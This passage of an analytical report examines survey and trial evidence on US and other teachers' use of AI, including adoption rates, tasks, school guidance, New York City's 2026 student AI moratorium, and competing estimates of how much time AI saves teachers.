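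HMH's figures, however, differ widely from those of other surveys in both 2023 and 2026. Its 10% in 2023 is well below the roughly one-third of teachers that RAND and EdWeek found had used AI that year, while its 80% in 2026 is well above the 62% in the Ipsos poll. HMH may have surveyed a different mix of educators, or its respondents may have changed from year to year. EdWeek's series and the random samples deserve more weight in judging whether AI is still gaining new users among teachers, but HMH's result makes it less certain that the trend is flat.

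### More users or more use?

Teachers' use of AI could be growing rapidly even if the number of users has levelled off, because Gallup's yes-or-no question counts occasional and weekly users alike. If 20 in every 100 teachers had moved from occasional to weekly use after the 2025 survey, the weekly share would have risen from 32% to 52%, but the total would still be 60%. The total would also stay the same if ten teachers stopped using AI and ten others started.

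EdWeek's headline figure has the same limitation. It combines the answers "a little", "some" and "a lot", so it doesn't change when a teacher moves from "a little" to "a lot". Garner raised a related question with Langreo about what "a little" or "a lot" of AI use looks like in practice.

The Ipsos poll offers a hint that use has become more frequent. Ipsos asked teachers how many days in an average school week they used AI for planning, preparation or administrative work. Their answers were:

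| Days per week | Share of teachers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 5 | 8% |
| Skipped the question | 2% |

In spring 2026, 53% of teachers reported using AI at least one day a week, compared with 32% in Gallup's survey a year earlier. Taken at face value, the surveys show that weekly use rose by 21 points while the share of teachers who used AI at all hardly changed. About 85% of those who had ever used AI at work would now be weekly users, up from about 53% of those who had used it during the year in the 2025 survey.

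The two questions differ too much for that conclusion to be reliable. Gallup asked how often teachers used AI for each of nine tasks and offered "monthly" and "once every few months" as answers. Ipsos asked for a whole number of days from 0 to 5. A teacher who used AI every other week would have chosen "monthly" or "weekly" for Gallup but had to round to 0 or 1 for Ipsos, and someone who likes AI might well round up. In the extreme case where everyone who answered "1" to Ipsos really used AI less than weekly, the weekly share would be 31%, almost exactly Gallup's figure from the year before.

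Weekly use could therefore have grown by anywhere from zero to about 20 points, before allowing for sampling error. Some increase is more likely than none, since it would take a lot of rounding up to account for the whole difference. Gallup could narrow the range by repeating its 2025 frequency questions.

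## What do teachers use AI for, and what guidance do they get?

Teachers use AI mainly for work they do outside class time, such as planning lessons and writing worksheets. Far fewer use it to grade or tutor students, and most have no guidance from their schools on either.

### Nine tasks

The table below gives results for the nine tasks in Gallup's 2025 survey, as shares of all public-school teachers, including the 40% who hadn't used AI that year.

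| Task | At least monthly | Once every few months | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing to teach | 37% | 17% | 46% |
| Making worksheets, assignments or activities | 33% | 18% | 49% |
| Adapting materials to students' needs | 28% | 14% | 58% |
| Administrative work, such as emails and reports | 28% | 12% | 61% |
| Making quizzes and other assessments | 25% | 15% | 59% |
| Having students use AI during lessons | about 18% | 9% | 73% |
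| Grading or giving feedback | 16% | 9% | 75% |
| One-to-one instruction or tutoring | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| Analysing data on students' learning | 12% | 8% | 80% |

Among teachers, 54% had used AI for preparation at least every few months, which is nine in ten of the 60% who used AI at all. Only about four in ten AI users had tried it for grading or feedback.

The five most common tasks all produce a draft that the teacher can correct before anyone else sees it. The other four involve students, their work or their records more directly. Teachers may be more cautious about grading because a wrong grade may go home with a child, while a bad quiz question is quick to fix. Convenience probably matters too, since a chatbot can write a worksheet from a one-sentence request, but a teacher who wants it to analyse test results first has to get them out of the school's system.

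How often teachers use AI for a task is a poor measure of how much they rely on it. A teacher who drafts 120 report-card comments with AI twice a year counts as a less frequent user than one who asks for a single warm-up question each month.

### Which teachers use it

AI use was lower in elementary schools (55%) than in middle schools (67%) or high schools (66%). By subject, it ranged from 71% among English teachers to 52% among elementary education teachers, with natural sciences at 66% and mathematics at 59%. English teachers handle a lot of text, which chatbots are good at producing and rewriting.

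Teachers with more than ten years of experience were less likely to have used AI. Among teachers with up to five years in the job, 69% had used it, as had 67% of those with six to ten years. The share was 57% for those with 11 to 20 years and 55% for those with longer careers. One possible reason is that newer teachers have fewer lessons already prepared, so they have more to write.

Suburban teachers were more likely to use AI (65%) than urban teachers (58%) or those in towns and rural areas (57%). This difference is less certain than the others. If each group were a third of the sample, the margin of error for the difference between any two would be about 6 points. The suburban lead of 7 to 8 points is only slightly larger than that, while the gap between elementary schools and the rest is about twice as large.

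High-school teachers were among the heaviest users of AI, but also among the most likely to oppose it in schools. A teacher can like AI for writing quizzes and still dislike its effect on homework. Gallup links the opposition to students' behaviour. In high school, 35% of students said that most or all of their classmates used AI when they weren't supposed to, compared with 24% in middle school.

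### One passage, three reading levels

Adapting a text is a common task that can go wrong in several ways. Suppose a seventh-grade history teacher has a 400-word passage on the Dust Bowl, the dust storms that ruined farms on the American plains in the 1930s. Most of the class can read it, but some students read at about a fifth-grade level and a few at about a third-grade level.

The teacher pastes the passage into a chatbot and asks for versions at the third-, fifth- and seventh-grade levels. A careful teacher also lists the terms every version must keep, such as "drought" and "erosion", and includes the question all the students will answer afterwards, "How did farming make the drought worse?" Without that question, the chatbot has little basis for judging which sentences it can safely cut.

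The three versions arrive in less than a minute, perhaps with a glossary. They will probably read smoothly, which makes mistakes easy to miss.

The teacher should first check that each version keeps the original's meaning. The original might explain that drought and farming together caused the disaster, because farmers had ploughed up millions of acres of grass whose roots held the soil in place. The easiest version might say only that the rain stopped and the soil blew away. That is true, but it doesn't let a student answer the question about farming. The weakest readers would then seem not to have understood the text, when their version had left out the answer.

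In fiction, the wording itself can be the point, and a plot summary would miss it. In the opinion piece *We Must Stop Using AI to 'Level-Down' Our Students*, Shuller, an English teacher, imagines how the line "Stay gold, Ponyboy" from S.E. Hinton's novel *The Outsiders* would read if simplified: "Keep being good and special, Ponyboy." Shuller was at first dazzled by a text-levelling tool but now prefers to help students through the harder text.

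The reading level also needs checking, because "third grade" is only the label the chatbot put on its own work. Many word processors can estimate the level with the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The sentence "Farmers had ploughed up the grass, so the soil blew away when the rain stopped" has 15 words and 17 syllables, which gives a grade of 3.6. Splitting it into "Farmers ploughed up the grass. The rain stopped. The soil blew away" lowers the grade to −0.3, below kindergarten. But the short version may be harder to understand, because without "so" the reader has to work out what ploughing had to do with the dust. The formula measures the length of words and sentences, so a good score doesn't guarantee that a child will follow the argument.

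Finally, the teacher should look for anything the chatbot has added, such as a date, a death toll or a farmer's quotation, and either find a source for it or remove it.

Teachers can reveal private student data in their first prompt. A teacher might type that Maria, who came from Honduras last year and has dyslexia, reads at a third-grade level, or paste in the class list with everyone's test scores. A description such as "a seventh grader who reads at about a third-grade level and is new to English" is enough. Deleting only the name doesn't always hide a student's identity, because a school may have only one dyslexic seventh grader from Honduras.

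Federal law gives families the right to see and protect their children's education records. New York State also requires every vendor that handles student information to sign an agreement on how it will handle that information, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. A teacher's personal free chatbot account is unlikely to come with such an agreement.

Many states promote ready-made curricula whose lessons build on one another, and supporters of these curricula warn against changes that make the work less demanding or remove context a later lesson needs. But 53% of teachers told Gallup in 2026 that using curriculum materials without any changes was unrealistic. AI makes adapting a text much faster, yet only 38% of the teachers had clear expectations about how they could adapt their materials.

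### What heavy users of MagicSchool did

*How Highly Active K12 Educators Are Using MagicSchool*, published in August 2026 by Stanford University's SCALE research initiative, analysed MagicSchool's activity records for about 87,000 US educators. These records show what educators actually did on that platform. MagicSchool offers more than 80 AI tools for teachers, including a lesson planner, a quiz maker and a general chatbot called Raina. The educators studied were the top 5% of users by number of days on the platform between May 2023 and November 2025, and each had visited on at least 52 days.

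Middle- and high-school teachers in this group concentrated on creating instructional materials, giving feedback and making assessments, while elementary teachers concentrated on student support, communication and administration. This fits their jobs, since a second-grade teacher marks few essays but writes to many parents. Raina was the most used tool, with about 18% of all threads (separate conversations with a tool), and its share was similar at every grade level. Tools for time-consuming routine work, such as rewriting a text or writing an email, were also among the most popular.

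The way MagicSchool sorts its tools may exaggerate the pattern among elementary teachers. Email Responder appears under both administration and communication, so one email to a parent could count in two of the categories these teachers favour.

MagicSchool's own list of its most popular teacher tools for 2025 partly supports the survey. The top three were for rewriting texts, making quizzes and making worksheets, all common uses in the survey. Rewriting came first on the list but behind lesson preparation in the survey. This may be partly because the survey counts teachers, whereas a platform may record three uses when one teacher adapts a passage for three reading levels.

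The 87,000 don't represent all teachers, or even all MagicSchool users, because 19 out of 20 users were by definition less active. People who tried the quiz maker, disliked it and left aren't in the sample, so it mostly describes people whose work suited the tools. The sample also favours early adopters. Someone who joined in May 2023 could reach 52 days of use by visiting less than twice a month, while someone who joined in September 2025 had to visit on nearly every school day.

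Many teachers on SchoolAI, a competing platform, used it only lightly. In *Analyzing Human-AI Interactions*, Leiva, Ribeiro and colleagues studied 4,422 teachers who used its chat assistants in October 2024. Even after they excluded anyone active on only one day, 42% of the remaining teachers had started just one thread that month, and fewer than 2% had started more than 20. About 74% of threads went to the general chatbot, compared with 18% for Raina among MagicSchool's heavy users. MagicSchool's longer menu may explain much of that difference, since SchoolAI offered only ten chat assistants.

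Heavy users also seem to use AI for different tasks. A separate Stanford analysis of 9,000 SchoolAI users found that the more teachers used the platform, the more they turned to tools for their own work, such as planning and grading, according to GovTech's *Stanford Study*. Very few were as active as MagicSchool's top group. The study's chart *Platform Usage Times, by Teacher Engagement Level* covers 3,884 "trial users" with two to seven days of activity and only 88 "power users" with 50 or more.

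Teachers also asked SchoolAI's chatbot for information about subject matter, a use that the survey didn't list separately. In just over half of the messages Leiva and colleagues studied, teachers asked the chatbot to make or do something, but the most common combination of purpose and topic was a request for information about subject matter. One teacher, for example, asked what a cotton broker was. Only 6.2% of messages were requests for professional documents such as emails to parents. The researchers used Google's Gemini to sort the messages, so these shares depend on how accurately it identified what teachers wanted.

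### Who gets guidance?

In early 2026, Gallup asked 2,069 public-school teachers what guidance they had received on using AI for ten work tasks. Ash and Senseman report that 18% had formal guidance, meaning a written policy or official instructions. 48% had only informal guidance, such as a conversation or a shared understanding among colleagues, and 34% had none.

The 18% includes teachers who had formal guidance on even one task, such as those whose school had a written rule about emails but nothing about lesson plans or grading. For any single task, fewer than one in ten teachers had formal guidance.

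Teachers were least likely to have guidance on the uses of AI that involve students most directly. Gallup found that 69% of teachers had no guidance, formal or informal, on using AI for one-to-one instruction or tutoring, compared with 58% for grading and feedback and 47% for making assignments and other class materials. These figures are based on teachers' own accounts, so a district policy that a teacher hadn't read would count as no guidance. That is probably the right way to count it, since an unread policy doesn't help the teacher.

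Guidance often leaves the decision to the teacher. Among teachers with guidance on AI for grading, 36% said it encouraged them to use AI, 10% said it discouraged them and 54% said it did neither. The 10% was the highest rate of discouragement for any task. Only 42% of teachers had any guidance on grading with AI, so about 15% of all teachers had been encouraged to do it and about 4% discouraged. The other four-fifths had either no guidance or guidance that did neither.

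Schools' guidance encouraged AI use more often for preparation than for tutoring. Among teachers who had guidance on a given task, 58% said it encouraged AI use for adapting materials, 54% for worksheets, 53% for preparing to teach, and 35% for tutoring.

Formal guidance encouraged AI use more often than informal guidance did. For making student materials, 69% of teachers with formal guidance said it encouraged AI use, compared with 51% of those with informal guidance. Fewer than one in ten teachers had formal guidance on any one task, so the 69% is based on at most about 200 people, but the 18-point gap is still too large to be explained by chance. The gap doesn't show that writing a policy makes a school more enthusiastic about AI. A district that has just paid for an AI product has a good reason to write a policy and encourage staff to use the product, while a wary principal may just give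 brief verbal guidance at a staff meeting.

### Training and school policies

A year earlier, only 19% of teachers told Gallup that their school had an AI policy. In the same survey, 31% had taken part in AI training from their school or district, 68% had not, and 52% had taught themselves.

The EdWeek Research Center's surveys showed that AI training has been spreading. RAND surveyed districts instead of teachers and found that the share offering it rose from 23% in autumn 2023 to 48% a year later, K-12 Dive reported. District figures can overstate how many teachers get training, because a district that trains 20 volunteers out of 500 teachers still counts as offering it.

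Schools in poorer areas received less training and guidance on AI. In autumn 2024, 67% of low-poverty districts had trained teachers on AI, compared with 39% of high-poverty districts. Only 13% of principals in the highest-poverty schools had received guidance on AI, compared with about a quarter in lower-poverty schools, according to Education Week. RAND researchers told the publication that better-off districts have more time and money to experiment, and that teachers in poorer schools use AI less, which puts less pressure on their leaders to provide guidance. If both explanations are right, the gap could sustain itself, because teachers without training have less reason to start using AI, and leaders who see little use have less reason to train them.

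The 2026 guidance survey shows a smaller gap in the same direction. Some 59% of teachers in the wealthiest schools had some guidance on making worksheets and assignments with AI, compared with 49% in the schools with the most students in need.

In 2024-25, 70% of teachers in schools with an AI policy had used AI, compared with 60% in schools without one. The survey can't establish why. A policy may reassure teachers who were afraid of breaking an unwritten rule, but schools where many teachers already use AI are also more likely to need a policy. Both AI use and policies could also be more common in wealthier districts.

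The quality of training also varies. An interviewee in Education Week's *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?* (2026) argues that it should cover teaching itself as well as saving time, for example how AI could help a teacher assess a student's thinking along the way. In the Dust Bowl example, a course limited to efficiency would show teachers how to request three versions but not how to notice that one of them left out the farmers.

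### New York's moratorium, and the rules for its teachers

On September 2, 2026, New York City, the country's largest school district, announced a moratorium on "student-facing" generative AI for the 2026-27 school year. The term means software that produces text, images or other content and that students use themselves. The moratorium runs from 2-K, the city's programme for two-year-olds, through eighth grade. It affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the total, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026).

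Mayor Zohran Mamdani said children need teachers and human connection, and have to struggle with hard problems on their own. He rejected what he described as the tech industry's view that AI in early education is inevitable. In *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*, an analysis for the civic technology group BetaNYC, Hidalgo (2026) credits organising by parents with forcing the decision.

High-school students face limits instead of a ban. They must take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and its risks, and up to 50,000 of them can use one of five approved products in supervised pilot classes. In all grades, there are exceptions for assistive technology for students with disabilities and for tools that students learning English need. No one can use companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that it was still unclear days before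 classes began which products the ban covered.

New York City's moratorium on AI for students, covered in ABC News' *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students* (2026), doesn't apply to teachers' own work. Teachers may use approved AI tools for lesson planning and operational tasks, but they may not use AI for grading, monitoring behaviour, or decisions about students such as placement, promotion and graduation, according to New York City Public Schools. They also remain responsible for the accuracy of whatever they produce with AI.

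Most of these limits predate the moratorium. In March 2026 the city published a first set of guidance on academic integrity, privacy and data security (New York City Public Schools, 2026). It already allowed AI for lesson ideas, research and some drafting, and prohibited it for grades and discipline, according to The Star's *In NYC classes, teachers can use AI to plan* (2026).

The rules allow the most common of the nine tasks in the 2025 survey. Teachers can use an approved tool for planning, worksheets, adapted passages and most paperwork. Through eighth grade, they can't have students use generative AI in lessons or get tutoring from it. Some cases are less clear, such as a teacher who sets the grade herself but uses AI to draft the comments, because the city's rule mentions grading but not written feedback.

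Before approving a tool, the city currently reviews data privacy and security. It doesn't yet assess bias or whether the tool works for teaching, although it has promised to expand the review. The teacher with the Dust Bowl passage could therefore use an approved tool, protect every student's privacy and still hand out a version that leaves out the farmers.

Hours after New York's announcement, Los Angeles imposed a moratorium on AI use on school devices for 2026-27, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026) pointed out that the country's two largest districts were then both restricting students' use of AI. In Chicago, school board candidates were signing a pledge that demands a three-year moratorium on generative AI. Ohio instead required every district to adopt an AI policy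 by July 1, 2026, according to the opinion site American Courant.

New York plans to spend the year studying the effects, and an advisory coalition of students, parents, staff and outside experts is due to report in April 2027. The effects will be difficult to measure because the ban covers every classroom through eighth grade at once, leaving no similar group of younger students in the city's schools for comparison. If reading scores rise, the increase could be due to the ban, the new limits on screen time or anything else that changed that year.

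### Formal rules or teachers' discretion?

Formal rules make the most sense for risks a teacher can't check alone. No individual teacher can negotiate a data agreement with a software company or inspect how it stores students' work. Grading also raises a question of fairness, because a teacher might mark one student's essay while a chatbot marks an equally good essay by another student in the same school. Leiva and colleagues call for clear school policies on AI in assessment that ensure a person reviews the result and no student is put at a disadvantage.

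Rules could also reduce the gap between richer and poorer schools if they come with training. *How State Policy Can Help Teachers Use AI Well*, from the National Association of State Boards of Education, says states can help give teachers more clarity and reclaim time. Ash and Senseman add that unclear expectations are associated with more burnout and lower engagement at work. That link is for job expectations in general, so it doesn't prove that an AI policy would reduce burnout.

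One argument for letting teachers decide how to use AI is that their work varies so much. An English teacher marking essays and a kindergarten teacher writing to parents need different things from AI, and one rule for both will probably suit neither. Teachers also know which students need a simpler passage and which would be bored by it. Written rules also go out of date quickly. New York announced its moratorium less than six months after its first guidance. And if approved tools are worse than the free ones, a strict policy might push teachers towards personal accounts, where student data has less protection.

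Leaving AI use to teachers' discretion can also protect sceptics. Formal guidance tends to encourage AI, so a teacher who would rather write her own worksheets might prefer her school to have no policy.

In surveys reported by eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise but is guidance keeping pace* (2026), 61% of parents and 55% of high-school students thought that more AI use could harm students' critical thinking, compared with 22% of district leaders. District leaders write many of the rules, so leaving policy to them alone could produce rules that most parents consider too relaxed. In an earlier survey cited by Gallup, more students said teachers should be allowed to use AI for tasks like planning lessons (51%, with 20% disagreeing) than for grading (39%, with 31% disagreeing).

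New York is roughly right about where teachers need binding rules on AI. Such rules suit student data, grades and decisions about a child's future, because mistakes there harm students, who may have no way to spot them. For a lesson plan or a worksheet, where the teacher sees the draft first, good training is likely to do more than a detailed rule. Nationally, schools have provided few rules and little training on using AI for grading, and 58% of teachers have no guidance on it. Of those who do, far more have been encouraged to use AI than discouraged.

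## How much time does AI save teachers?

Estimates of the time AI saves teachers range from about 15 minutes to 5.9 hours a week. The highest estimate, which is also the best known, comes from Gallup's spring 2025 survey of public-school teachers. The 64% result that Brenan reported in October 2026 can't be converted into hours.

### How Gallup got to 5.9 hours

Gallup estimated the time saved on each task separately. It asked teachers who used AI for a task at least monthly, and who noticed a change in how long the task took, to estimate the difference in hours per week, to the nearest half hour. Gallup counted time saved as positive, extra time as negative and no effect as zero. For each task, it trimmed the estimates at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles to deal with unrealistic answers, such as savings longer than a teacher's whole working week.

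Gallup then added up each teacher's results for six tasks: making worksheets, making assessments, adapting materials, grading and feedback, analysing data on students' learning, and administrative work. It left out the other three tasks in the survey (preparing to teach, having students use AI in lessons, and tutoring) to avoid counting the same hours twice.

Teachers who used AI weekly saved an average of 5.9 hours a week, based on their estimates of how much time it saved or added on each task. For example, if a teacher estimates that AI saves her two hours a week on worksheets, one on quizzes and an hour and a half on emails, but adds half an hour to her grading, her net saving is 2 + 1 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 4 hours.

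To turn this into "six weeks a year", Gallup multiplied by the average number of weeks in a teacher's contract and divided by the contracted hours per week:

5.9 × 37.4 ≈ 221 hours a year

221 ÷ 37.5 ≈ 5.9 weeks a year

The two contract figures are almost equal, so they cancel out, and the number of hours saved per week is about the same as the number of weeks saved per year. A teacher who saves two hours a week, for example, saves about two weeks a year. The result also depends on the length of the work week used. Teachers told Gallup that they work about 50 hours a week, and at that length 221 hours is only 4.4 weeks.

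In its press release, *The AI Dividend* (2025), the Walton Family Foundation wrote that teachers who use AI weekly "save an average of 5.9 hours per week". This figure is an average of teachers' own estimates, although the wording makes it sound like a measurement.

For each of the nine tasks, between 60% and 84% of those who used AI for it told Gallup that it saved time, and no more than 7% said that it took longer. Gallup didn't ask people who had stopped using AI for a task about time savings, so these shares leave out anyone who quit because AI was slower.

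### The average over all teachers

Only 32% of teachers used AI weekly. Spread over the whole profession, their savings come to

0.32 × 5.9 ≈ 1.9 hours per teacher per week

Including the time saved by lighter users would raise the average above 1.9 hours. Lighter users made up 28% of teachers, and those who used AI monthly estimated that they saved 2.9 hours a week. If all lighter users had saved that much, the average over all teachers would be 2.7 hours (1.9 + 0.28 × 2.9). Many used AI less than monthly, so the average based on Gallup's data is between 1.9 and 2.7 hours.

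The monthly users' estimate is hard to believe, though. A saving of 2.9 hours a week is more than 12 hours a month. A teacher who used AI once a month for each of the six tasks would have to save about two hours each time, or about six hours if they used it for only two tasks. More likely, some teachers reported what they saved each time they used AI instead of what they saved per week. If all the monthly users did that, their real saving was about 40 minutes a week. The weekly users' estimate of 5.9 hours could contain the same mistake, because they also gave estimates for tasks they did with AI only once a month.

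Gallup found that AI saved 2.3 hours per teacher per week in schools with an AI policy and 1.7 in schools without one. It described the first figure as 26% greater, apparently because it divided the difference by the larger number. Relative to 1.7 hours, the increase is 35%. Most of this increase is due to more teachers using AI weekly in schools with a policy. Weekly users saved 6.0 hours in schools with a policy and 5.6 in schools without one, a difference of 7%.

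### The lower figure from NPR and Ipsos

A year later, Ipsos asked teachers roughly how much time they saved because of AI tools in their teaching.

| Time saved per week | Share of teachers who had used AI for work |
|---|---|
| More than 5 hours | 8% |
| 3-5 hours | 14% |
| 1-2 hours | 34% |
| Less than 1 hour | 29% |
| None | 14% |

NPR's own story on the poll, which Michigan Public carried as *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet*, reports that 63% saved two hours or less. That is a share of all 339 teachers who had used AI for work, including the 14% who saved no time, though it is easy to misread as a share of only those who saved time. About three-quarters of the teachers who saved any time saved two hours or less. Adding the 14% who saved none brings the share of all AI users who saved at most two hours to 77%.

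Ipsos didn't publish an average, but we can make a rough estimate from the table. If the top group saved seven hours each and everyone else was at the middle of their range, the average AI user saved about 1.8 hours a week. Assuming ten hours for the top group raises the average only to about 2 hours. The average across all teachers, including the 37% who had never used AI for work, is a little over an hour a week.

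Ipsos's 1.8 hours isn't directly comparable with Gallup's 5.9, because Ipsos included people who had used AI only once or twice, while Gallup's figure is for weekly users, who were about 53% of its AI users. For a fairer comparison, we can assume that Ipsos's weekly users were the 53% of its AI users who saved the most time. Under the same assumptions as before, they saved about 3 hours each, or 3.4 if the top group saved ten hours. Gallup's figure is still nearly twice as high, even though this method favours Gallup as much as possible. With only 339 respondents, Ipsos's percentages could be off by about six points, which isn't enough to explain the difference.

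Improvements in AI can't explain the difference either, because they should have made the Ipsos figure higher, since that poll came a year after Gallup's.

### Why the two surveys disagree

The way Gallup defined and added up tasks probably explains much of the gap between its estimate and Ipsos's. Gallup asked for up to six separate estimates and summed them, while Ipsos asked for one. People often arrive at a larger total when they estimate the parts of something than when they estimate the whole, partly because they round up small amounts. For example, a teacher who saves ten minutes a week on each of six tasks may be reluctant to enter zero for any of them, having just said that AI saves her time. If she enters half an hour for each, her total is three hours instead of one.

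Some of the six tasks also overlap, even though Gallup dropped three others for overlapping. A teacher who has a chatbot write a worksheet at three reading levels could count the same saved hour under both "making worksheets" and "adapting materials".

Ipsos's question may instead have pushed answers down. Three of its five options were for two hours or less, and people who aren't sure of a number tend to assume the middle of a list is normal. The middle option, one to two hours, was the most common answer.

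Both surveys also relied on teachers to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. A teacher who now writes a unit test in an hour may compare that with the longest she ever took to write one, or forget that she used to adapt last year's version in twenty minutes.

Finally, the teachers who chose to use AI every week probably had more to gain from it than other teachers. But Gallup's report says the time-saving dividend pays "only for those who invest", which suggests that other teachers could save as much time once they learned the tools.

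The Ipsos result is a better guide than Gallup's to how much time a typical AI user thinks they save. Several features of Gallup's method push its total up, and the monthly users' answers suggest that at least one of them had a real effect. Some users do save six hours or more, but fewer than one in ten AI users in the Ipsos poll reported saving more than five.

### Two trials of lesson planning

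The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that tests teaching methods, commissioned the National Foundation for Educational Research to run two randomised trials of AI for lesson planning. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the first, which the Hg Foundation also funded. The second tested Aila, a lesson-planning assistant made by Oak National Academy, and the charity reported its results in *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*.

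| | ChatGPT trial | Aila trial |
|---|---|---|
| When | Summer term 2024 | Autumn term 2025 |
| Who took part | 259 science teachers in 68 schools | 464 primary teachers in 108 schools |
| Age of students | 11-13 | 7-11 |
| Rule for the comparison group | No generative AI | No Aila, but other AI tools allowed |
| Weekly planning time with the tool | 56.2 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Weekly planning time without it | 81.5 minutes | 3 hours 19 minutes |
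| Saving | 25.3 minutes (31%) | 49 minutes (about a quarter) |

In the ChatGPT trial, the researchers randomly assigned 34 schools to each group. Teachers in the ChatGPT schools received an online guide to using it, and both groups followed their instructions for ten weeks. Each week the teachers recorded in an online diary how long they spent preparing science lessons for these year groups. The researchers compared the two groups over weeks six to ten, after the novelty had worn off and the ChatGPT teachers had time to learn the tool.

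A weekly diary is more trustworthy than a guess about a whole school year, but it is still a self-report. The teachers also knew which group they were in, so those testing a tool meant to save time might have rounded their planning time down.

The saving was larger than it looks, because the diary covered only part of the job. NFER's *Using ChatGPT in lesson preparation* reports that the average teacher taught these classes for about five hours a week and used ChatGPT for only about a third of the lessons, usually for a single activity such as a quiz. A teacher who saved time at the same rate across 20 hours of lessons a week would save about an hour and forty minutes a week. This is a guess, because lessons for older students take different preparation, but it is close to the average in the Ipsos poll.

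Aila saved a smaller share of planning time, perhaps because teachers in the comparison group could use ChatGPT or anything else except Aila. The trial therefore measured what Aila added to the tools teachers already had, and Aila's saving compared with using no AI could be larger. In addition, 19% of the teachers encouraged to use Aila never did. Aila builds lessons from scratch, and many experienced teachers preferred to adapt plans they already had.

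Teachers in the Aila trial's comparison group recorded a total of 3 hours and 19 minutes a week on lesson planning and resource preparation, less than the 5.9 hours a week that weekly AI users in Gallup's survey claimed to save. Both figures could be right, because Gallup also counted grading and paperwork, and American teachers may prepare more of their own materials. But most AI users in the survey didn't use it for grading, so a large part of the 5.9 hours would have to come from worksheets, quizzes and emails.

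### Did the lessons get worse?

Teachers can save time by preparing worse lessons, so the ChatGPT trial also compared the quality of sample lesson resources from both groups. A panel of science teachers ranked the resources without knowing how they had been made or what the project was about. The trial found no evidence of a difference in quality.

This evidence is reassuring but weak. Poet and Aston note in *Teachers' use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* that they received fewer resources than they had hoped for, and that teachers chose which ones to send. Teachers probably sent their best. If ChatGPT had made their average worksheets slightly worse but not their best ones, the panel would have seen no difference. A small sample can also miss a real difference. The result therefore makes a large drop in quality unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

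### What happens without a comparison group

At the start of the ChatGPT trial, teachers spent about two hours a week preparing for these classes. By the second half, the group avoiding AI spent 81.5 minutes. The two figures may not be exactly comparable, but planning time seems to have fallen by more than half an hour without ChatGPT. NFER notes that end-of-year exams may have changed teachers' workload that term. Researchers who had studied only the ChatGPT group would have seen a fall from about 120 minutes to 56 and might have concluded that the tool saved more than an hour, when it really saved 25 minutes.

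*Shiksha Copilot* (2025), a study of an AI lesson planner in low-resource Indian schools, compared the same teachers before and after they got the tool and found an average saving of 2.02 hours a week on lesson planning. More active users saved 2.64 hours, and less active users saved 1.50. The large saving among less active users is a reason for caution, because it suggests that something else also reduced their planning time, or that they remembered their old workload as worse than it was.

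The savings also varied widely, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 4.1 hours, twice the average. If the savings followed a bell curve, about three in ten teachers saved no time or spent longer on planning than before.

Much of the time AI saved teachers in India was on paperwork. They had been handwriting lesson plans in a format the authorities required, and the AI's plans met the requirement with few changes. Teachers without that requirement couldn't save that time, so AI will seem to save more in school systems that demand more needless writing.

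### Danish teachers

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) provide a much larger check in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. They surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations, including teaching, in late 2023 and again in late 2024. Each survey received about 25,000 complete responses, which they linked to government records of pay and working hours.

Users of AI chatbots reported saving 25 minutes on days when they used one. The typical user used one only every third or fourth day, and the average saving was 2.8% of all working hours, or about an hour in a 37.5-hour week. Teachers in schools that didn't encourage AI use reported the smallest saving, 0.6%, or a little under 15 minutes a week. Gallup's 5.9 hours would be 16% of the same week.

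The difference is partly because the Danish figures include occasional users and cover only chatbots. But the Danish workers also estimated their own savings, so self-reporting alone doesn't explain why Gallup's figures are higher. Humlum and Vestergaard treat their 2.8% as a possible upper limit, citing earlier research on Microsoft's Copilot in which people may have overestimated their gains.

They also explain why trials in other fields have found much larger gains, often above 15%. Those trials mostly tested jobs such as customer support, marketing and software development, where chatbots are useful for much of the day. Teachers reported saving about half as much time as workers in those jobs. They spend most of the day in front of a class, where being able to write worksheets faster doesn't help. The trials also resembled workplaces where the employer actively supports AI use, and many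 real users don't have that support.

Humlum and Vestergaard also used employment records to compare how pay and hours had changed since the launch of ChatGPT for chatbot users and for similar people who didn't use chatbots. The updated version of the study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), follows workers to December 2024 and finds differences close to zero. Average effects larger than 2% were very unlikely, and none of the 11 occupations showed a significant change.

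This is weaker evidence about teachers than it seems. Employers' records of a salaried teacher's hours may largely reflect the contract and miss marking done at home on weekends. An effect below 2% could also have gone undetected, and 2% of a 37.5-hour week is 45 minutes, about what Aila saved. Still, the records make it unlikely that chatbots had shortened the official working week by several hours.

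The Danish surveys and the ChatGPT trial predate current AI tools. Teachers in the trial used ChatGPT 3.5, the free version in summer 2024, which couldn't make images or diagrams for science lessons. Current tools make fewer mistakes and can do more of the work, so they could save more time. There is little sign of this so far in teachers' answers. The Ipsos poll from spring 2026 still suggests that the average user saves less than two hours a week.

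### Time spent checking

What a teacher gains on a task is the time it would have taken by hand, minus the time she spends on the AI version:

net saving = time by hand − (writing the request + checking the result + fixing mistakes)

The time AI saves varies a lot from one task to the next. Michele Naber, a biology teacher in California, told NPR that AI had cut the time it takes to write multiple-choice questions from more than an hour to five minutes. Joann Purcell, who teaches math near Chicago, found that AI wasn't reliable enough to write math questions. She said she might as well write the questions herself if she had to hunt for mistakes.

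Both can be right. A biology teacher can probably see at a glance whether a question about cell membranes makes sense, but a math teacher has to solve each problem to check the answer, which may take as long as writing one.

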